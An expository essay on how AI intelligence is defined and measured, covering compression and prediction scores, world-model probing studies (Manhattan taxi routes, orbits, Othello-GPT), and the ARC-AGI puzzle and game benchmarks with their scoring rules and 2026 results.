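Huang and colleagues call this relationship a "universal principle", which is too strong. Only 19 of the 31 models were general-purpose models tested on all the benchmarks, so the overall figure is based on 19 at most. They also left the three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, after finding signs that these had been trained on the test questions. Excluding them was reasonable, and the problem shows an advantage of compression as a score, since a tester can replace text that has leaked into training data far more easily than an exam. But larger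 models with more training tend to improve at both compression and exams, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the two are the same ability.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) re-examined the question for programming, on the grounds that earlier work had treated code as a kind of natural language. Code has strict syntax and allows none of the ambiguity of ordinary prose, so a relationship found in prose might not hold for code.

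### Gamez's measure P

Compression scores suit systems that read files. In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, David Gamez describes a measure called P, which he designed to also work for animals and robots. He based it on the hypothesis that prediction is the most important component of intelligence. P scores an agent on how well it predicts its own future inputs, rather than the world as an observer sees it. Gamez gives the example of a human, a dog and a simple robot in the same room. It would be unfair to test the human on smells, the dog on colours it can't see, or the robot on anything its distance sensors miss.

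The calculation starts with a single prediction. The agent gives a probability for each possible reading of a sensor, and the tester compares these with the true probabilities using the Hellinger distance:

H = √( ½ Σ (√p − √q)² )

Here p is the predicted probability of a reading, q is its true probability, and Σ sums over all possible readings. The distance H is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch, and the agent earns 1 − H. If there is always a wall, an agent that considers a wall and an empty square equally likely earns 0.46. An agent that is certain and wrong earns 0, whereas its log loss would be infinite.

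The tester adds up these matches over every sensor, every moment predicted and all the situations the agent can tell apart. This total counts easy predictions as much as hard ones, so the tester multiplies it by the compressed length of the predictions divided by their uncompressed length. An agent that correctly predicts an endless row of zeros therefore earns almost nothing, because the row compresses to a tiny fraction of its length.

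When the agent faces several environments, the tester also corrects for similarity between them. The tester adds up the agent's results and multiplies the sum by a factor, which is the complexity of all the environments described together divided by the sum of their separate complexities. Suppose an agent earns 100 in each of two nearly identical mazes. Describing both mazes together takes hardly more than describing one, so the factor is about 1/2 and the agent scores about 100, not 200. For two unrelated environments, the factor is close to 1. Gamez estimates these complexities with compression programs.

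Gamez calls the result crystallized intelligence, the psychologists' term for stored knowledge and skill. He defines fluid intelligence, which normally means the ability to deal with new problems, as the rate at which the crystallized score is rising.

He tried the measure on a simulated agent in mazes made of walls, empty squares and rewards. The agent could sense what was on its own square and on the squares in front and to either side. It could turn or jump forward, and it used its experience to predict what it would sense after each move. Where it had no experience, it gave every reading the same probability. The software first switched off learning and tried every move in every location to find the true probabilities. It then switched learning on and compared the agent's predictions with the true probabilities as the agent explored.

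Gamez could calculate both scores in real time, which no one can do with the original universal intelligence formula. Gamez (2025), in *P*, added a second experiment with an agent that predicts time-series data. These experiments show that the calculation works on small systems, but they don't test whether the scores agree with other evidence of intelligence.

Under the definition of fluid intelligence, an agent's score in a maze oddly falls to zero once it has learned everything about the maze, because it can't improve any further. A slower learner that is still making mistakes would score higher.

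Gamez admits several other problems. A system could fill its memory with counters that go up by one at each step, predict them all perfectly, and collect a little credit for each in every environment. He suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little connection with the outside world. Random guessing also earns credit, as the 0.46 above illustrates, and he considers subtracting what a guesser would get. A harder problem is deciding what counts as an internal state or a prediction. A programmer can identify the relevant variables in a small simulation, but a brain has neurons, groups of neurons, electromagnetic waves and blood flow, none of which is labelled as a prediction.

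### Two definitions from 2026

Chen kept prediction but concluded that it was not enough. He compared six definitions of intelligence, based on IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward optimisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction. He judged each by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a scientific definition should stay close to the everyday concept, use exact terms, lead to useful laws and measurements, and be simple. Prediction did well on usefulness and simplicity but was too far from the everyday concept.

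Chen's replacement, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". It has three parts. Spontaneous prediction is slow, needs no outside trigger, and involves updating probabilities as evidence comes in, as when someone plans a route across a city. Reactive prediction is quick and relies on recognising patterns, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. Gainability is the ability to get good outcomes from predictions, which depends on thinking of possible actions and judging how good the resulting states would be.

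In one of Chen's examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses cheaply and rents them out at harvest time for a fortune. Their forecasts are equally good, but Chen considers the second person more intelligent. He proposes testing a laundry robot similarly in a simulated world, by asking it when to hang out the clothes and bring them in, then checking how wet they are at the end.

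The repair requires somebody to decide what counts as a benefit, a kind of judgment the predictive approach was meant to avoid. Chen accepts this, and notes that an animal licking its wound looks intelligent to observers who think licking helps and unintelligent to those who think it causes infection. He gives no rule for weighing accuracy against benefit, so the definition can't rank an excellent forecaster with few ideas against a poor one with many.

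Chen concludes that the AI agents now in wide commercial use are not intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. This is hard to accept, because an agent that plans a program, runs it and tries another approach when it fails seems to be using prior knowledge, reasoning and feedback, the three ingredients of Chen's own account of spontaneous prediction.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, starts from the difference between memorising answers and being able to work them out. He defines a system's intelligence density as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by the length of its full description in bits:

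I = log N / C

Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help shorten the description of the other. A system "knows" a subject if N grows without limit as the questions get larger while C stays fixed.

Multiplication shows how this works. A table of the 100 products of single digits takes about 700 bits, for a density of about 0.01. A table with 10,000 entries takes about 70,000 bits, for a density well below 0.001. The method taught in schools needs the small table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits in all, and works for numbers of any length. Its density is about 0.02 for two-digit numbers and 0.8 for hundred-digit numbers, and it keeps rising as the numbers get longer. An electronic adding circuit falls between a table and a general method. It is far more compact than a table but needs more hardware for longer numbers, so Choi says it computes sums without knowing addition.

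This captures a difference that a test score can miss, since the table and the method give the same answers to every question in the table. But the formula doesn't measure whether the answers are right. Choi acknowledges this, and treats a system that produces endless wrong answers as a powerful but badly calibrated generaliser. He also grants that a source of truly random symbols technically passes. A program that repeats whatever the user types seems to pass too. Its description is tiny, and unrelated inputs give independent outputs, so it would have a higher density than the multiplication method. Choi replies that correctness has to be judged separately, for a specified subject. The tester then needs an answer key again, whereas with log loss the actual outcomes serve as the key.

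### The choice of data

No lossless compressor can shorten every string. There are 1,024 strings of 10 bits and only 1,023 shorter strings, so at least one 10-bit string must stay the same length or get longer. A prediction score therefore depends on the data the tester chooses, much as a universal intelligence score depends on the choice of reference machine.

Huang and colleagues tested how much the choice of text matters for language models. The correlation became significantly weaker when they compared mathematics benchmarks with compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge benchmarks with compression of code. Even a slight mismatch weakened it. For MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, the correlation was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks. For mathematics problems that the models solved by writing programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers gave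 a stronger correlation than either alone. A tester therefore has to know which ability to measure before choosing the text, and compression then no longer measures intelligence in general.

Gamez holds that a system is intelligent only with respect to some set of environments. That seems right, but it rules out a single score that covers all environments.

Log loss also gives every symbol the same weight, regardless of its importance. In a medical note, failing to predict the word "not" before "allergic to penicillin" may add no more bits to a model's loss than failing to predict an unusual adjective. When the loss is averaged over millions of characters, performance on spelling, names and turns of phrase can hide how well the model predicts the few words that matter most.

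### Predicting without acting

Gamez considers it an advantage that P does not measure success in action. He describes two agents that work out the same plan for moving a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to carry it out. A measure based on reward would wrongly give the stronger one a higher intelligence score.

A passive predictor may lack more than the physical means to act. An agent has to think of something to try, and a forecaster that only answers the questions it is given never shows whether it could. An agent also needs to know what would happen if it intervened, which can differ from what usually happens. If doctors give a certain drug to the sickest patients, a model trained on hospital records might correctly predict that patients on the drug die more often. It would be a mistake to conclude that stopping the drug would save them. This problem can arise no matter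 how low the model's log loss on the records is, and it is separate from whether accurate prediction requires a world model.

Gamez's maze test addresses part of this problem, because the agent has to predict the result of each possible move and the software checks every prediction. But the agent's score still doesn't depend on choosing good moves. A reward square is just another sensor reading, so an agent that predicted rewards perfectly would lose no points for never collecting one.

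Generating a continuation is harder than scoring one. Delétang and colleagues gave Chinchilla the left half of each row of an image and had it generate the right half, pixel by pixel. The results looked plausible at first but got worse as errors built up. During compression, the model predicts each symbol from the true previous symbols, but during generation its input includes its own earlier output, mistakes included. Delétang and colleagues note that there is no strong theoretical guarantee that a good compressor will generate good samples, although in practice it often does.

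### Training for usefulness

Developers usually build a chatbot by training a base model to predict enormous amounts of text, then fine-tuning it to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Huang and colleagues tested only base models. They argue that fine-tuned models are no longer general-purpose compressors because fine-tuned models predict responses to queries rather than arbitrary text. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much fine-tuning worsens compression.

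A helpful assistant can score worse than a base model even though most people would rather use the assistant. Suppose that half the time, a question on a web forum is followed by another question instead of an answer. A base model that has learned this gives the second question a probability of 1/2, so encoding it takes 1 bit. A helpful assistant predicts an answer and might give another question a probability of 1/1,000, so encoding it would take about 10 bits.

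Defenders can say that the underlying ability comes from the first stage and that fine-tuning only directs it. Huang and colleagues lean toward this view and suggest comparing a base model's compression with the benchmark scores of the assistant made from it. They cite early evidence of this link in mathematics, but only for the Llama family of models. If the link holds up, compression would still be a good guide for developers choosing which base model to fine-tune. It would be less useful to a user comparing two finished assistants, because one developer may have fine-tuned its model much better than the other. A tester could score the assistants on how well they predict good answers instead of ordinary web text, but would first have to decide which answers are good.

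## Tests of whether a good predictor has a model of the world

Some definitions of intelligence require a model of the world. Under one such definition, an intelligent being gets models of reality from experience, teachers or inheritance, corrects them when its expectations fail, and uses them to decide what to do. A cat is intelligent in this sense because it aims its pounce at where the mouse is about to be. A system without such a model would not qualify, even if its predictions had a low log loss.

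Correct answers alone don't show that a network has a good world model, because it may instead have a large collection of shortcuts that work on the questions it usually gets. Researchers also use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they apply it to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and that one can even regard a policy as containing a model. It adds that a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. A subway map, for example, gets the distances wrong but still works for changing trains.

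### The map in a taxi network

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next direction in routes through Manhattan without showing them a map. They generated the routes over a street graph with 4,580 intersections, using the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Each route was written as an origin and a destination, followed by a list of compass directions. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. Another learned from 31 million routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks.

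All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100 percent of the time, and the shortest-route network found the true shortest path for 97 percent of trips it had not seen in training.

A high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two players dropping discs into a Connect Four grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board can still make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. The researchers prove that a network has recovered the whole map if it allows exactly the legal turns after every possible route, but a nearly perfect network may be far from recovering it.

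Their own test uses two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Anyone with a map would allow the same continuations after both. The table gives the results as percentages. For the detour columns, the researchers gave each of the network's turns the stated probability of being replaced by a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Position readable inside the network | Same continuations after both routes | Valid trips, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
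|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91 | 10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92 | 5 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

The two networks trained on efficient routes were almost useless once they left those routes. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added errors to true routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so scattered errors alone didn't explain the distortions.

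The drawing makes the random-walk network look worse than it is. The network finished 97 percent of its trips when half its turns were replaced, which is hard to do without something like a map. The same-continuations test is also strict, since it counts a turn as allowed whenever the network gives it a probability above 1 percent. There is no similar evidence in favour of the shortest-route network.

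### Orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets from the geometry of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity that also solved problems Kepler's geometry couldn't. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

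Then they gave the network a new task with few examples. A learner with little data has to fill the gaps somehow, and the way it does so reveals its assumptions. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, gravitational force should have been easy for it, because force follows from the two masses and the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained the model further on 1 percent of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities did well.

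In a larger test, they trained the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. Five samples gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none was Newton's. The same program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to answers from a method that had the true state.

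The strange formulas don't show that the network applies five laws of gravity. A formula search always returns a formula, and if the network's answers are simply bad, the best fit will be nonsense.

The results were also poor in two tests that address a possible objection, that the task was unfair because the network was given only paths, and a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a star. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the planet's mass made no difference. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, and gave it two known values for every orbit it had to extend.

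The network therefore had no version of Newton's mechanics that it could readily apply to a new problem. It may still have had something like Kepler's ellipses, which are a model of where planets go. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can test only for a model that the researcher specifies in advance.

### The board in an Othello network

Researchers can also look for a world model inside a network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The game is played on an 8-by-8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them over, so one move can change many squares. Each move in the training data was one of 60 labels, and the data included no description of which squares were neighbours.

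After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate was only 0.02 percent.

They then trained probes, small separate programs that read information from a network's internal activity, to identify whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time at the best layer of the network, compared with 26.2 percent at the same layer of an untrained one. Simpler probes, which could only take weighted sums of the activity, were always wrong at least 20 percent of the time.

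How well simple probes can read the Othello board from the network depends on how the squares are labeled. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it encodes squares as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that with these labels even simple probes were almost perfect in the deeper layers. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test on seven families of language models and argues that its evidence for a learned board is more direct.

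A network might not use the board to make its predictions, even if a probe can read the board from its activations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out that probing only finds correlations. The taxi networks support this point, because a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90 percent of the time in networks that couldn't handle a detour.

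Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output for one square switched to the opposite colour, without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions shifted toward moves that would be legal on the altered board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the hidden board to a grid of two kinds of seeds, arranged to match your game by something nearby that has been calling out legal moves. The intervention is like swapping one seed and then hearing a different call. Of these experiments, it provides the best evidence that a predictor uses a model of its world.

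Vafa and colleagues tested whether Othello networks predict the same continuations after different openings that lead to the same board. A network trained on random games did well. One trained on championship games failed for most pairs of openings, and broke down as soon as the researchers forced it into unexpected moves. As with taxi routes, random data produced the better model, presumably because skilled players reach only a small part of the possible positions.

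Even a network that tracks the board may not use that information for other tasks. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further on new tasks that depended only on the board, then checked whether the networks gave the same answer for identical boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. The trained networks tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When one of them had to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but left the set of legal moves unchanged, so its model was better suited to predicting legal moves than to counting discs.

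### What an agent's choices reveal

The taxi, orbit and Othello networks learned by prediction, but a different argument concerns agents that pursue goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that is good at a wide range of goals must represent the world internally. For such agents, this rules out an approach that the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991. He held that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without an internal representation.

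The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent always sees the true state, has at least two actions to choose from, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one room and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

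Richens and colleagues then show how to work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a sticky door opens when pushed. The tester gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button and then push the door 50 times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times, or press the right button and then push 50 times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. The button the agent presses first shows which result is more likely according to its policy.

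The tester repeats the question for different values of k. If the door opens 30 percent of the time, a perfect agent goes right when k is 14 and left when k is 15. The switch happens at 15 out of 50, which gives the tester an estimate of 30 percent. Nobody has to push the door, because the first choice is enough. If P is the true probability, the theorem guarantees that the error in the estimate is at most

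√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an event has a probability of one half and the agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. With 201 sub-goals, it is at most 0.05. A less reliable agent gives a looser bound, but longer goals can make up for that.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed some goals completely, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The average error was still low, and it shrank as the agent became competent at longer goals.

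The result requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent which only pursues goals it must reach in the very next step can be optimal even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its policy. Even a good long-range planner may model rare events poorly, since the error may be large relative to a very small probability.

The theorem also doesn't cover how the agent stores or uses what it has learned. Richens and colleagues state that they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. A table listing the right first move for every goal would satisfy the theorem, although few people would call it a model. Such a table would be impractically large, because the number of possible goals grows very rapidly with their length.

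Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. The second extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which may then achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes attributes this to the theorem defining goals in terms of the true states. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the hidden world.

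This is consistent with the taxi results. The shortest-route network completed only 8 percent of its trips with 10 percent detours, so it was far from competent at a wide range of goals, and the orbit network did not choose actions.

### Hidden rules and changed worlds

Researchers usually can't inspect the internals of the strongest commercial models, so they test their behaviour instead. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let people and AI models explore 43 small grid worlds with no goal or reward. They then changed something and asked the player to spot a change in the rules, fill in a hidden part of the picture or reach a target arrangement. Humans beat all five models in every type of task, though the human score was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, not the average. People also restarted the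 worlds far more often, apparently to repeat an experiment, while Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds.

Those models are several generations old. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 70 text games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the games, and Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. With a short description of the rules, but no advice on strategy, Gemini won 69. It could clearly play the games, but without the description it usually lacked a model of how they worked.

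Later results were much higher. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. In a basic harness, the model won 11, 16 or 19 games, depending on how much reasoning it did. It won 19, 20 or 21 with Schema, a harness that has the model write its understanding of the game as a program. Schema checks the program against every earlier move, reports any wrong prediction, and stops a plan as soon as the game departs from it. The world model is then a file that anyone can read and run, so nobody has to infer from behaviour that it exists.

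A model can write an accurate program and still play inefficiently. In a puzzle game from another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves made so far. Without a tool for searching ahead in the program, the model took 233 actions to finish the next level, compared with 65 with the full harness.

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict a simulated society, which is harder than discovering the rules of a small game. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations trade, ally and fight. The researchers asked eleven models to forecast the game, infer hidden facts such as which civilization was most aggressive, and predict the effect of an intervention. For the interventions, they saved a game, changed one thing, such as a civilization's treasury, and ran both versions forward.

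GLM-5.3, the best forecaster of quantities, scored 0.37, where 0 matches simple trend extrapolation and about 0.68 is the best possible score. It did slightly worse than chance at inferring the civilizations' traits. GPT-5.6 Sol forecast less well but inferred traits best.

All eleven models did badly at predicting the size of an intervention's effect. An exact prediction scores 1 and a prediction of no effect scores 0. In the main setting, every model scored below 0, from −0.08 for Claude Opus 5 to −0.65. Most got the direction right more often than chance, but they overreacted. They changed their forecasts about as much after a meaningless edit as after a real one, although some of that change may be due to inconsistency between two separate answers. Li, Yu and colleagues call the models "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators". They did not test GPT-6 Astra, and they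 tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on only a tenth of the benchmark, at medium reasoning effort.

They also had four of the models advise another AI agent playing the game. Advice from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol raised the agent's score by more than a point compared with having it review its own plans. Advice from Kimi K3, which forecasts better than either, lowered the score. Four advisers are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the idea that a player needs to know what its actions will change. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted interventions better when it had to write and run a simulator, much as GPT-6 Astra improved with Schema.

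### When behaviour is evidence of a model

Success on a test is evidence of a world model to the extent that shortcuts would have failed. Ordinary test questions are poor evidence because they resemble the training data, so the same shortcuts work on both. Detours, new tasks and interventions are better, but how much better depends on what was in the training data. A detour departs further from that data if a network was trained on shortest routes than if it was trained on random walks. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial language model was trained on, which is a good reason to use newly invented games and keep most of them private, as Battleday and colleagues do.

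Failure is harder to interpret because, as Richens and colleagues point out, an agent may have an accurate model and plan badly with it. Their method could therefore underestimate what the agent has learned. A tester can check whether a missing model caused the failure by supplying one. Gemini's jump from 18 wins to 69 is good evidence that it had been losing because it didn't know the rules. If it had kept losing, the cause would more likely have been its planning or memory.

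Even if a system has a model of the world, behaviour alone may never show whether the system uses it. The Othello researchers could change one square in the network's internal representation of the board and see its predictions change to match. Similarly, anyone can edit a program that Schema has produced and see whether the plan changes. An outside tester who can only put questions to a system can't run this kind of test.

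A positive finding also applies only to the questions tested. The random-walk network's model of Manhattan is good enough to route a taxi around a closed street, but not to draw a reliable map.

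## Efficient learning and the ARC-AGI puzzles

Two systems can end up with equally good models of a game after very different amounts of practice. François Chollet built his definition of intelligence around that difference. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring new skills across a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how hard the tasks were. Without some technical weights, his formula is an average over the tasks of

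skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are whatever the system brings to the task, such as an animal's instincts or rules a programmer wrote in. Experience is the relevant information the system receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond the practice. Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity to define it as the fraction of the shortest test-passing program that the best program for the practice examples doesn't supply. If the shortest program is 100 bits long and the practice program supplies 60 of them, the difficulty is 0.4. A test that repeats the practice examples has a difficulty of zero, so even perfect skill at it adds nothing to the system's measured intelligence.

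Suppose two learners both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task of difficulty 0.5. One needed 2 units of priors and experience, and the other needed 20. The first scores 0.2 and the second 0.02.

Chollet divides by priors and experience because developers can produce skill by supplying more of either. With enough training games or hand-written rules, they can make a program that is extremely good at chess or Go but still can't play anything else. In his view, the program's skill then reflects its developers' intelligence and resources more than its own intelligence.

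A high score on this measure is not the same as being useful. Most patients would choose a surgeon who has done an operation a thousand times over a gifted beginner who has done it three times. Learning efficiency matters more when a task is too new for anyone to have practised it.

Chollet's measure, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it. Chollet therefore built a set of puzzles as a practical test.

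### From puzzles to games

Researchers now call the 2019 puzzles ARC-AGI-1, where ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, then a new "before" grid. The solver must work out the rule and produce the "after" grid. A simple rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell is one of ten colours.

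The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. People have this knowledge without special training, so the puzzles are a fairer comparison between people and machines than an exam in law or history would be. Every puzzle is different and comes with only a few examples, which was supposed to make memorised answers and huge training sets useless.

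Chollet and Mike Knoop later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which develops the tests and runs competitions. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a history of the scores. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models made their breakthrough with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. Models that answer without reasoning first still did badly in March 2026.

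ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules that had several steps or in which one shape stood for something else. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds for one from the second. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent, for 20 cents of computing per puzzle. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90 percent on both sets by July 2026.

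The foundation believes that developers of the leading models have, on purpose or by accident, trained some of this skill into them. A laboratory can have a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful solutions. After millions of these, the model has little left to work out during the test. The foundation noticed a sign of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt never mentioned ARC or assigned colours to the numbers in the grids, yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. This is good evidence that the model had been trained on ARC data, but it does not show how much that data contributed to its score.

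ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it to reproduce a small picture in the corner. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones.

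The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". By their test, two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, the foundation published 25 as a demonstration, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and keeps 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

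Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each one. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score only 48 percent on the public games. Alberto's statement that humans reliably score over 90 percent is hard to reconcile with this estimate.

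### The scoring rule and its revisions

The ARC-AGI-3 score compares how many actions an AI and people need to finish a level. If the human baseline is *h* actions and the AI takes *a* actions, the AI earns (*h*/*a*)² for the level, up to a cap. An AI that takes 100 actions when the baseline is 10 earns 1 percent. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25 percent. Without the square it would earn 50 percent, which the foundation thought too generous. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer before a move doesn't lower the score.

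The foundation has revised both the baseline and the cap. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the baseline at the March launch was the second-best of the ten players, and an AI got no extra credit for beating it. By the April version of *ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline was the "upper median". The foundation ranks everyone who finished the level by number of actions and takes the middle player, or whichever of the middle two took more actions if there is an even number of players.

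This made the test easier. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions, and an AI needs 40. The AI scores (30/40)², or 56 percent, under the March rule and 100 percent under the April rule.

The April report also raised the cap, so that an AI can earn a little extra for beating people. A cap is still necessary, because an AI that found a 2-action trick on a 20-action level would otherwise earn 10,000 percent. But the report describes the new cap in two incompatible ways. Its text limits the score for a level to 115 percent, while its printed formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132 percent. In November, Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave the formula with the cap applied after squaring, which agrees with the April text. On the best reading, the current rule for a level is

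S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

with h as the upper median.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last a weight of 5/15. The score for a game also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that gets stuck on the last of five levels scores at most 67 percent, however efficiently it played the first four. The final score is the average over all games. A surplus on one level can make up for a shortfall on another in the same game, so an AI can score 100 percent without matching people on every level.

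### Scores in 2026

The best commercial model in the April report was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.5 percent. The foundation later reviewed 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models often understood individual moves but not the game as a whole. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its sixth step that one key turned the container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 took one game for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves as a result.

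The table gives scores in percent on the semi-private games. The two harnesses are explained below.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | |
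| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that the foundation released on December 4 along with the results of its annual competition. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25 percent, up from the previous year's winning score of 24 percent. Four teams passed 85 percent, the threshold for the grand prize, which nobody had reached before. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on the track's public leaderboard.

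Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 percent, followed by Chen with 71.16 percent and a team from Nvidia with 59.30 percent, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The $700,000 grand prize for this track remains unclaimed.

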